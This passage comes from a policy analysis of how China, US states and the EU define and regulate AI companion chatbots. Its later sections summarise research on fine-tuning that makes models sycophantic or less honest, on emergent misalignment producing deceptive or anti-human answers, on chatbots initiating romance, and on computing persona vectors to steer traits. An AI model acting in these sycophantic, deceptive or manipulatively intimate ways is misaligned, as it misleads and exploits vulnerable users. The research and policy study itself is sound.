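| Companionship for minors | Guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other covered services if the child is under 14 |
| User clearly at risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |

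The lighter rule on training data weakens one argument for reading the definition narrowly, because covering a general-purpose assistant would now burden its provider less. But the new wording supports a narrow reading more directly than that argument did.

### What "continuing" changes for an assistant

Under the draft, one sympathetic reply might have been enough to bring a chatbot into scope. The word "continuing" should prevent this. If an assistant consoles a student about a failed exam and the student never mentions their feelings again, the assistant has not provided continuing emotional interaction.

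The measures don't specify how long an interaction must continue, so they could refer to one long conversation or to a relationship that lasts for weeks. English accounts don't settle this, since Jiang uses both "sustained" and "continuous", while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) uses "ongoing". The difference matters most for a chatbot without memory, which can talk about loneliness for three hours but can't continue the conversation the next day. California's phrase "multiple interactions" has the same ambiguity.

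It is also unclear how many users must have this kind of relationship with a chatbot for the measures to cover it. Suppose an assistant has 50 million monthly users and 0.5% of them come to it for comfort several times a week. Emotional support is a tiny part of what the assistant does, but 250,000 people get it there. By comparison, a companion app must submit a safety assessment once it reaches 100,000 monthly users. The assistant falls outside the measures if regulators look at its typical user, but there is a good case for covering it if they look at how many people depend on it.

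The measures exclude work assistants and educational services only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework tutor that comforts the same lonely student every evening could therefore fall under the measures, even though it is an educational product. A work assistant that meets the condition is already outside the definition, so the exclusion changes nothing for it. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes both categories as exempted technologies, which wrongly suggests that belonging to one of them is enough.

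The list still has some practical value because it shows officials and companies which products the regulator considers ordinary. It doesn't mention general-purpose assistants, but people use them mostly for the activities on the list. The assistant from the earlier comparison, with its warm tone and memory, would probably have met the draft's definition. Under the final text, its provider could reasonably argue that it is a tool for knowledge and work, but that argument gets weaker as more users treat it as a confidant.

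An assistant that the measures don't cover must still follow other Chinese rules. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures supplement China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which applies generally to services that generate content for the public. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, also describe separate draft rules for virtual humans and standards for humanoid robots. China can therefore define companion services narrowly without leaving other chatbots unregulated, unlike a jurisdiction that has no other rules for chatbots.

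### Hong Yanqing's two-of-three test

While the draft was open to revision, Singer and Sheehan suggested a middle way between covering only companion apps and covering all chatbots. The regulator could target "a type of behavior displayed by different AI products" instead of a product category. It would then need a precise way to identify when ordinary dialogue becomes emotional.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had already proposed one. As Singer and Sheehan summarize it, the test has three criteria:

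1. The AI system can recognize emotions, and this function is currently active.
2. The result of the recognition affects the system's output.
3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that meets at least two of these criteria is an emotional interaction, and the regulation applies to it.

The criteria overlap. A recognition result can't affect the output unless recognition is active, so any dialogue that meets the second criterion also meets the first. The two-of-three rule is therefore equivalent to:

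emotional interaction = recognition is active AND (its result affects the output OR the style is empathetic)

The test always requires recognition, so an empathetic style is not enough by itself. The result therefore depends on what "recognition" means. Some products have a separate classifier that labels each message as angry, sad or neutral, and an inspector could check whether it is switched on. But a language model can infer a user's mood from the text while composing its reply, without a separate classifier. A narrow reading counts only a separate component as emotion recognition, while a broad reading also counts the model's own inference.

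In two invented dialogues, the products have no separate classifier. In the first, a user asks a general-purpose assistant to improve a cover letter, adding that they feel worthless after twelve employers rejected them. The assistant answers that twelve rejections would discourage anyone, then provides an edited letter. In the second, a user tells a virtual partner that nobody called today. The character replies that it is sorry the day was so lonely, that it missed the user and that it wants to hear everything.

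The table assumes that a "structured" style means a recognizable pattern, such as naming the user's feeling, accepting it and offering support.

| Criterion | Cover letter, narrow reading | Cover letter, broad reading | Virtual partner, narrow reading | Virtual partner, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition is active | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its result affects the output | No | Yes | No | Yes |
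| Structured empathetic style | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional interaction? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The narrow reading wrongly excludes the virtual partner, the product that prompted the regulation, because the character meets only the third criterion. The broad reading correctly includes the virtual partner but also wrongly includes the cover letter dialogue, which contains one kind sentence.

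Safety features cause another problem, even on the narrow reading. Suppose an assistant uses a separate classifier to detect suicidal users and shows them a crisis message. The classifier recognizes emotion and its result changes the output, so the dialogue counts as an emotional interaction. The operator could avoid this by removing the classifier, which would make the product more dangerous. A standard based on Hong's test should therefore ignore emotion recognition that serves only to protect users. The measures require covered providers to respond when they find a user in extreme distress, so a test that discourages other companies from looking for such users would work against the regulation's purpose.

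Hong's proposal responded to the draft, which didn't require continuing interaction. The final wording allows a narrower reading that counts a service only if the same user has such dialogues repeatedly. This would exclude the cover letter but still cover the virtual partner. But to apply this rule, a provider would have to keep a record of each user's emotional conversations, and some users would reasonably object to that more than to an unregulated chatbot.

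### Looking at the relationship instead

Dong and Wang criticize the final definition because "emotional interaction" remains highly abstract and vague. They fear that regulators will spend limited resources on low-risk services, while companies pay for compliance that protects nobody. To fix this, they first distinguish functional interaction, which serves to inform, teach or complete a task, from emotional interaction, which builds or maintains a bond.

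They see little need for a complicated technical breakdown of the kind Hong proposed. The tone of a single exchange matters less to them than whether a stable emotional relationship forms, and they suggest four signs of one:

- The system interacts with the same user continuously over many turns, instead of completing a single task.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences.
- Its replies go beyond the task to soothe the user, maintain the relationship or provide companionship.
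- The main function of the service is to build something like a human relationship, and not to get a particular job done.

These signs handle the two dialogues better than Hong's criteria do. The cover letter shows at most a trace of the third sign, while the virtual partner would normally show all four. The signs are less helpful for an assistant with memory that a user consults about work during the day and about a divorce at night. With this user, the assistant shows the first three signs but not the fourth. Dong and Wang write that a service need not show all four, but they don't say how many are enough or which matters most.

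Their proposed replacement for Article 2 gives more weight to purpose. It would cover services whose "main function or feature" is to establish, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. Its typical cases include AI pets, virtual companions, non-medical emotional counseling and products that simulate relatives, teachers or colleagues. It excludes, among other products, game characters that stick to the game and auxiliary services for functional tasks such as answering customers' questions or explaining schoolwork.

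This proposal would give most companies a clearer answer than the official text. A general-purpose assistant would usually fall outside the definition because emotional relationships are not its main function, although the words "or feature" leave some doubt. The homework tutor that comforts a student every evening might also fall outside it because its provider set it up to explain schoolwork, whereas the official exclusion wouldn't cover that tutor. The proposed lists of included and excluded cases can also conflict. An AI teacher is included because it simulates a relationship between teacher and student, but excluded because it explains schoolwork.

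If people become dependent mostly on products sold as companions, Dong and Wang's version covers the right services at a lower cost. If many become dependent on ordinary assistants, it misses those assistants, as other purpose tests do.

### The missing standard

Chinese regulators often leave such questions to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan describe how the 2023 regulation on generative AI made broad demands about content, and TC260 explained several months later how companies should test their training data and outputs. The regulation on labeling AI-generated content and its accompanying standard both took effect on September 1, 2025.

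The standard for anthropomorphic services is expected later. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), it will be mandatory, with basic and enhanced levels of requirements. TC260's new working group on AI security discussed the proposal at a meeting that ended on April 3, a week before the final measures appeared. The standard then needed substantial revision to match the measures, and the group's leaders expected approval for publication in April 2027, nine months after companies had to start complying with the measures.

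The proposal focuses on data security, content safety and risk management. Participants debated whether its classification was too coarse, but finer security levels wouldn't necessarily settle what counts as a continuing emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan expected the definition to be a key issue for the standard, and Hong, who sits on the committee, could bring the two-of-three test into the discussion.

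Even a good test for individual dialogues couldn't trigger all of the duties, because some apply before any dialogue begins. A chatbot can show a crisis message or a reminder to take a break once a conversation becomes emotional, but its provider must collect the user's age and an emergency contact at registration and assess the service's safety before launch (and again when it adds relevant features). The standard therefore needs a second rule so that providers know in advance whether their service as a whole falls under the measures.

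### What the assistants removed

Without a standard, some companies removed the features most likely to cause trouble. The blog post *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026) reports that the companies behind three of China's most popular AI apps announced removals in late June and early July. Tencent withdrew Yuanbao's feature on June 30. ByteDance and Alibaba scheduled the removals from Doubao and Qwen for July 15, the day the measures took effect.

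The companies called the removed products *zhinengti*, a word that usually translates as "agents" but that Chinese companies also use for chatbots with a fixed persona. According to Maynard, the apps were removing companions, role-play characters and persona chatbots that users had built, and would keep their task-performing agents, which were a separate product line. The news could look like a retreat from AI agents in general because "agents" in English suggests software that plans and carries out tasks.

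Maynard attributes the removals to the new measures but does not quote any company giving that reason. The timing and the close match between the removed characters and the definition make that explanation likely. Local enforcement may also have contributed. Shanghai's internet regulator reported that a campaign against abuses in AI applications had removed more than 14,000 user-built companion chatbots that broke the rules.

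Under the measures, these companies could keep offering companion characters to adults, but they would have to identify minors, block their access to virtual partners and relatives, watch for signs of dependence and submit safety assessments. They would also be responsible for the characters their users had invented, possibly a very large number.

Keeping a side feature was probably not worth putting a general-purpose assistant with tens of millions of users at risk. The authorities can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check a covered app's safety assessment and act against apps that break the rules. The fines are too small to explain the withdrawals, since they reach at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health.

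Removing the characters makes it easier to argue that the remaining product is a tool for knowledge and work. But users can still tell the assistant itself about a bad day and come back the next evening to continue. The definition depends on continuing emotional interaction and doesn't require a named character, although a company can find and delete named characters much more easily than it can find such interaction.

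## Exemptions, intended purpose and the general-purpose assistant

American operators, like the Chinese companies, can argue that an assistant is a work tool. The AI companion laws of New York and California give that argument a legal basis because they exclude various tools for work, research and customer service. The wording of the exemption often decides whether a law covers a general-purpose assistant. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their key products.

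### Three ways to exempt a work tool

California's exemption depends on how a bot is used. Under SB 243, a bot is not a companion chatbot if it is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information" (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). A general-purpose assistant can hardly qualify because of the word "only". Even if 99% of its conversations are about spreadsheets and reports, some users will also talk to it about their personal lives.

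Before the governor signed the bill, *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), by the law firm Crowell, warned that the law could cover shopping assistants that remember preferences, banking bots that help customers manage stress and "study buddy" chatbots. The firm advised companies to limit what their chatbots do or to document that the primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Limiting the chatbot fits the exemption, but documenting a primary purpose helps little because the exemption requires that people use the bot only for exempt purposes. The word "only" is easy to overlook. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) leaves it out when it summarizes the exemption as covering chatbots "used for customer service, internal productivity".

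SB 243 also exempts some stand-alone voice-controlled speakers, provided the device "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and is unlikely to elicit emotional responses. This exemption depends on the speaker's behavior, whereas the main definition is based on what a chatbot is "able" to do. If a company ran the same assistant in a speaker and a phone app, the law might cover only the app.

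Adam's Law, the 2026 act that added age checks and audits, also exempts some chatbot providers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a university, but not a high school, is exempt from being an operator if it offers a chatbot exclusively for educational settings. An entity that offers one exclusively to its personnel for use at work is also exempt.

New York's Article 47 exempts systems by purpose. The New York State Senate's text excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. This exemption depends more on the company's choices than on what users do, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant has a good argument for it if the company mostly sells help with writing, coding and research. The exemption can apply even when a system's behavior meets the law's definition. Asking about the user's mood every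 day could complete the three acts in that definition, but the assistant would still be exempt if it were designed and marketed mainly for work.

Article 48, New York's law on unsafe features for minors, doesn't include this exemption. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) uses the definition of an AI companion from paragraphs (a) and (b) of Article 47, but not the exemptions in paragraph (c). Article 48 has its own, much narrower exemptions. A customer service bot or research tool is exempt only if the operator offers it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Only systems that businesses use internally or for employee productivity don't have to meet the second condition. A general-purpose assistant can therefore be exempt from Article 47 but covered by Article 48.

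"Unable" is a capability test, and it is hard for a language model to meet. A shop's chatbot that receives 5,000 off-topic questions a day and turns away 99.9% of them still answers about five. Under a literal reading, a chatbot could also fail the condition because of a safety feature. If a customer writes that they want to die and the bot replies with the number of a crisis line, it has responded on a topic outside its purpose. A court would probably avoid that result, but the legislature could have prevented it with an exception for safety messages.

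The federal GUARD Act's exemption is slightly more forgiving. The U.S. Senate's reported text excludes software that cannot respond on "a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose, so software that gives a few off-topic answers might still be exempt. But the software's responses must also be "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

The table shows whether each exemption would apply to four products.

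| Product | SB 243 | Article 47 | Article 48 | GUARD Act, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant sold mainly for work | No | Probably | No | No |
| Coding assistant that will also discuss a breakup | Only if nobody uses it that way | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Airline bot meant to discuss only flights | Yes | Yes | Only if it cannot discuss anything else | Probably |
| Assistant that an employer gives only to staff | Only if staff use it just for work | Probably | Yes | Not needed, since the bill covers only chatbots offered to the public |

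The tradeoff is clearest for the coding assistant. Article 47 exempts it even if some programmers confide in it every night, while Article 48 covers it whether or not programmers use it that way.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives purpose a much larger role. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence comes from the provider's own instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness. (Safety components of some regulated products are high-risk too.)

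Companionship is not on the list, so a virtual partner is usually not a high-risk system. Its provider must still make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Whatever a product's purpose, the act also bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age.

General-purpose assistants fit this approach badly, although the act's recitals state that people may use one as a high-risk system by itself. A provider that advertises its assistant for ranking job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose. A provider whose instructions and marketing clearly exclude that use has a good argument that its assistant has no such purpose. It is harder to classify an assistant whose provider promises help with "any task" and never mentions hiring.

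The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the act's bans to general-purpose systems and expect providers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses that they can reasonably foresee. The rules for high-risk systems are less strict. A provider has to consider foreseeable misuse when managing the risks of a system that is already high-risk, but such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk.

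This approach lets a provider work out its duties before launch, but it relies mostly on evidence the provider writes. If a million people fell in love with an assistant sold for office work, its intended purpose would stay the same unless the provider changed how it described or promoted the product.

### Looking past the label

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, gives the company less control over whether its chatbot is covered. The law covers generative AI that holds conversations similar to a patient's confidential talks with a licensed therapist, but only if the supplier represents that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. It exempts tools that only play scripted exercises or only direct people to a human therapist.

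A disclaimer is therefore useful evidence for the company, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose an assistant's home page advertises help with emails, and a user spends weeks discussing panic attacks with it. The assistant sets goals, reviews the user's progress and suggests exercises. Someone who saw only the home page wouldn't take it for a mental health service, but someone who read the conversations might. Whether the law covers the assistant depends on which of them counts as the reasonable person, which the definition doesn't specify. Many people also believe that any modern assistant can help someone manage anxiety, so the law has to rely mainly on the requirement of therapist-like conversations to limit its scope.

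SB 243 also refers to a reasonable person, but to set a duty for operators the law already covers. They have to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human.

Under American law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, officials can infer the firm's "objective intent" from its claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. They can also consider the firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the firm doesn't advertise. Since 2021, the regulation has specified that a firm with an authorized device doesn't intend a new use merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. That protection doesn't cover an assistant that was never authorized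 as a device, although the firm's knowledge would still be only one piece of evidence.

Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

If a companion law used the same kind of evidence, a company that knew many people treated its assistant as a partner couldn't rely on its marketing alone. But such a law would also discourage companies from studying emotional use, because the findings could be used against them, and a company that never looked could plead ignorance. A legislature that adopts this test should therefore also require large operators to measure how people use their products.

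*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, "regardless of its designer's intention". This definition suits research on harm, but a regulation that used it to set its scope would cover an assistant that provided companionship to even one user.

### How much emotional use there is

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers were prompts that had a language model check for signs such as loneliness, expressions of affection or the assistant's use of a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest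 users on at least one day.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small group even among the heaviest users. In a closer analysis of about 6,000 power users, who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

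The main analysis covered only voice conversations, so these results don't measure the share of emotional conversations on ChatGPT as a whole. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text.

The same project included a 28-day randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT for longer tended to be lonelier, to socialize less and to show more signs of dependence. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT in total, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more.

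Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. The company removed writing tasks such as stories and used an automated tool to find conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. It found 131,484, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all sampled conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

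The low figure for romance partly reflects Claude's training, which discourages such role-play. Removing fictional dialogues may also have excluded some relationships that users carried on as stories. More importantly for a legal definition, Anthropic didn't analyze individual users, so the 0.5% could come from many people who each had one such conversation or from a few who had them every day.

A later Anthropic analysis, described in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, found that about 6% of one million Claude conversations sought personal advice, and 12% of those, or about 0.7% of all conversations, concerned relationships. The 6% includes questions about careers and personal finance that may have no emotional motive, so it doesn't show that emotional use doubled.

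### Relationships that began with other tasks

Some people form relationships with a general-purpose assistant without looking for one. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum about AI partners. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had developed unintentionally from practical use, and in 6.5% the user had deliberately sought a companion. Most posts apparently fit neither category, but about 61% of those that fit one described an unplanned start (10.2 / 16.7). Agreement with a second model's labels was only moderate, so these shares are approximate.

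The forum posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems more often (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or the companion app Replika (1.6%). Users of the other apps have their own forums, so these figures don't show that most AI relationships involve ChatGPT. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.5 million members for the Character.AI forum and 27,000 for the forum in the study.

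*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews about relationships with general-purpose chatbots. None of the 13 interviewees reported having wanted a romance at first. Three had started with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with creative writing or role-play. Some said the chatbot took the initiative, for example by suddenly calling the user "wife". The researchers looked for people already in such relationships, so the interviews can't show how often practical use leads to romance.

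Anthropic observed that long coaching or counseling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, a milder version of the same change. A purpose test applied at launch would miss these cases because neither the company nor the user had planned them.

Practical roles aren't necessarily safe either. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They linked companions acting as coaches to disruption of daily life or offline relationships in 25% of cases, a higher rate than for romantic partners. They inferred these problems from the posts, without clinical diagnoses. Because they chose forums about social uses of AI, the result is weak evidence about ordinary work tools. But it is a reason not to exempt a companion merely because its company calls it a coach.

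### What share should count

The exemptions already imply different limits on how much companionship an exempt product can provide, though neither limit is based on evidence about harm. The wording "used only for" allows none, while "primarily" might allow it in up to half of a product's conversations if a court judged the term by use.

A legislature could set a numerical share instead, but it would have to define carefully which conversations count. Based on Anthropic's 2025 figures, Claude would exceed a threshold of 1% of conversations if all emotional conversations counted, but not if only companionship and role-play did.

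An average over conversations also doesn't show how concentrated the use is. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users who each have 20 conversations a month, and 0.5% of all conversations involve companionship. If that use is spread evenly, each person has one such conversation every ten months, and probably nobody has a relationship with the assistant. If 1% of users account for all of it, 100,000 people each have ten such conversations a month. The concentration that Phang and colleagues found suggests real use is closer to the second case.

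Laws on sustained relationships with AI should therefore count the users who have them. For example, a law could count the people for whom companionship makes up more than a quarter of their conversations over three months, with a minimum number of conversations to exclude occasional users. It could require audits once a company has enough of these users, because a company with 100,000 of them can afford audits even if they are only 1% of its customers. Break reminders and similar protections could apply only to accounts that meet the test, so that people who only edit spreadsheets don't see them.

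A law based on counting users would require operators to classify private conversations and link the labels to user accounts. OpenAI's researchers classified conversations without any person reading them and kept only the labels, but they also linked the labels to accounts to follow people over time. The law should therefore limit how long operators can keep the labels and bar them from using the labels for advertising.

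## How fine-tuning, persona prompts and long conversations change behavior

A count of users who treat an assistant as a companion can go out of date because the assistant's behavior may change after release, which is called behavioral drift. Further training, the instructions and stored memories that accompany each message, and long conversations can each make an assistant act more like a companion.

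Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can change the probability P(b|x) of a behavior b for every input x. Prompts, memory and conversation change x but not the parameters. The input includes the operator's system prompt, any stored notes about the user and the conversation so far, as well as the user's latest message. A request for a recipe after three hours of talking about loneliness is therefore a very different input from the same request in a new conversation.

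### Training a model to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound friendlier: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply with more empathy, validation and informal language, without changing its content. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies.

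The warmth measure compared how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off. Human raters also found the tuned models warmer. A few thousand examples were enough to change how a model addresses people.

The training also made the models less accurate, although the researchers had told GPT-4o to avoid this when it rewrote the replies. On four sets of questions with known answers, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most did equally well on general tests of knowledge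 and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the change.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so warmth looked like the cause.

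Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, almost ten times its original size, and added a control by training models on the original replies with the tone unchanged. The table shows how scores changed relative to the untuned models. Truthfulness and factual recall are in percentage points, and empathy is in points on CounselBench, a test of replies to people seeking counseling.

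| Model | Truthfulness, original tone | Truthfulness, warm | Recall, original tone | Recall, warm | Empathy, original tone | Empathy, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −0.22 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

Accuracy fell about as much without the warm tone as with it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, general conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. Differences between the two controls may partly explain the disagreement. One control used cold rewrites, which make replies more direct and may help accuracy. The other used the original replies, which came from earlier versions of ChatGPT and may have made newer models behave more like older ones.

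Warm training also did some harm in their experiments. Most of the accuracy losses disappeared in a second round, which used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniformly warm training still lowered the honesty score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. All three models scored higher when the training used a warm tone only for emotional topics.

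For laws on AI companions, the empathy scores matter more than this dispute. Every model scored about one point or more higher on empathy after warm training than after the same training in the original tone. Both studies therefore support the claim that fine-tuning can change a model's manner. Neither tested whether the warm models professed affection or asked unprompted questions about feelings, and empathetic replies alone don't amount to a simulated relationship.

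### The compute needed to change a model's manner

The formula for training compute shows how cheap such a change is. Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested took fewer than ten million tokens to train. They trained for ten passes through the data but tested the versions saved after two. Even if all 3,667 replies had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, two passes would have come to about 7.5 million. For the four open models, they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. This avoids roughly a third of the computation, because the backward pass doesn't have to compute updates to the original parameters.

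At the speed assumed in the earlier hardware example, one chip would do 4.2 × 10^18 operations in about three hours. In practice, a model of this size needs several chips to fit in memory, and the researchers used three for Llama-70b. They tuned GPT-4o through a service OpenAI sells, without using any chips of their own.

A compute threshold can't be used to distinguish a neutral assistant from the same assistant retrained as a girlfriend, because the fine-tuning takes only about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU's criterion for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, is about 24,000 times higher, and California's threshold of 10^26 is about 24 million times higher. California's SB 53 adds fine-tuning to the compute of the original training run, but that makes no practical difference because a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has already used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the tuning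 adds 0.00007%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can change its behavior on other tasks, which an operator might not expect. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on examples in which the assistant answers ordinary programming requests with insecure code. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the resulting model gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

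The result matters for behavioral definitions because nobody trained the model to give such answers. An operator that tunes an assistant to sell subscriptions could similarly change how it talks to lonely people. This is only an analogy, since the experiment showed a spread towards harmful answers, not companionship. But behavior can also spread from harmless training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Woodruff in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough.

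Rao and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. The first round of risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of risky advice.

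The protection turned out to be an artifact of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The replication therefore reproduced emergent misalignment but didn't show that lasting repair was as easy as it had seemed. An operator that corrects a drifting chatbot with a little extra training shouldn't assume the correction will last through the next update.

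Models also differ in how susceptible they are to misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on eight kinds of misaligned behavior and found that their susceptibility spanned almost the full range of its measure. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but across the group newer models weren't consistently less susceptible than older ones. Fine-tuning also made every model less coherent, and two lost more than five points of capability, so some of the apparent misalignment in the weaker models may be poorer answers.

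### Computing a direction for a trait

Persona vectors offer a partial explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including an Anthropic researcher, introduced them in 2025. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space along which a trait, such as sycophancy, gets stronger.

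The computation needs only a description of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the following steps:

1. Write one set of instructions that tells the model to show the trait and another that tells it not to.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets, and keep the answers that really do or don't show the trait.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer.
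4. Subtract the mean of the answers without the trait from the mean of the answers with it.

In symbols, with h(r) for the average activation of an answer r:

v = mean of h(r) over answers with the trait − mean of h(r) over answers without it

Steering strengthens the trait by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, or weakens it by subtracting that multiple.

The same vector can help to predict what a training dataset will do. Chen and colleagues measured how far the replies in the dataset lie along v and compared them with the replies that the model would have written to the same prompts:

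projection difference = mean of h(training reply) · v − mean of h(model's own reply) · v

Suppose v represents affection towards the user. If the model's own replies average 2 along this direction and the replies in a sales dataset average 5, the difference of 3 is a warning that training on the dataset will make the model more affectionate, even if no reply contains the word "love". A dataset that averages 2.1 should have little effect. To estimate how much more affectionate the model will become, the developer would have to compare the difference with results from earlier training runs. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions on traits including sycophancy, and *Where is the Mind?* describes the vectors as predicting and controlling the shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

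Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026) that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. An operator that can read the model's activations could therefore get some warning before fine-tuning it, but the customer of a closed model usually can't read them.

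Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if a judge model scored it at 70 or more out of 100 without steering, and "steerable" if it started lower but rose by at least 10 points with steering. Empathy was natural in both models. Steering brought out boundary-violating intimacy and premature reassurance, which neither model showed strongly by default.

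Ordinary assistants thus already seem able to act as overly intimate confidants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for several traits form early in a model's original training on text. Directions from those early stages could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B assistant. Later training changed how strongly the traits appeared but didn't build new directions for them. This fits how little effort warmth training takes, since it only has to strengthen a manner the model has already learned from human writing.

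### Instructions, characters and memory

Prompts can change behavior without any training. An operator can write in the system prompt that the assistant is a cheerful friend called Mia. A user can often do the same through a settings page or in the first message, and some apps let users publish their characters for others to use.

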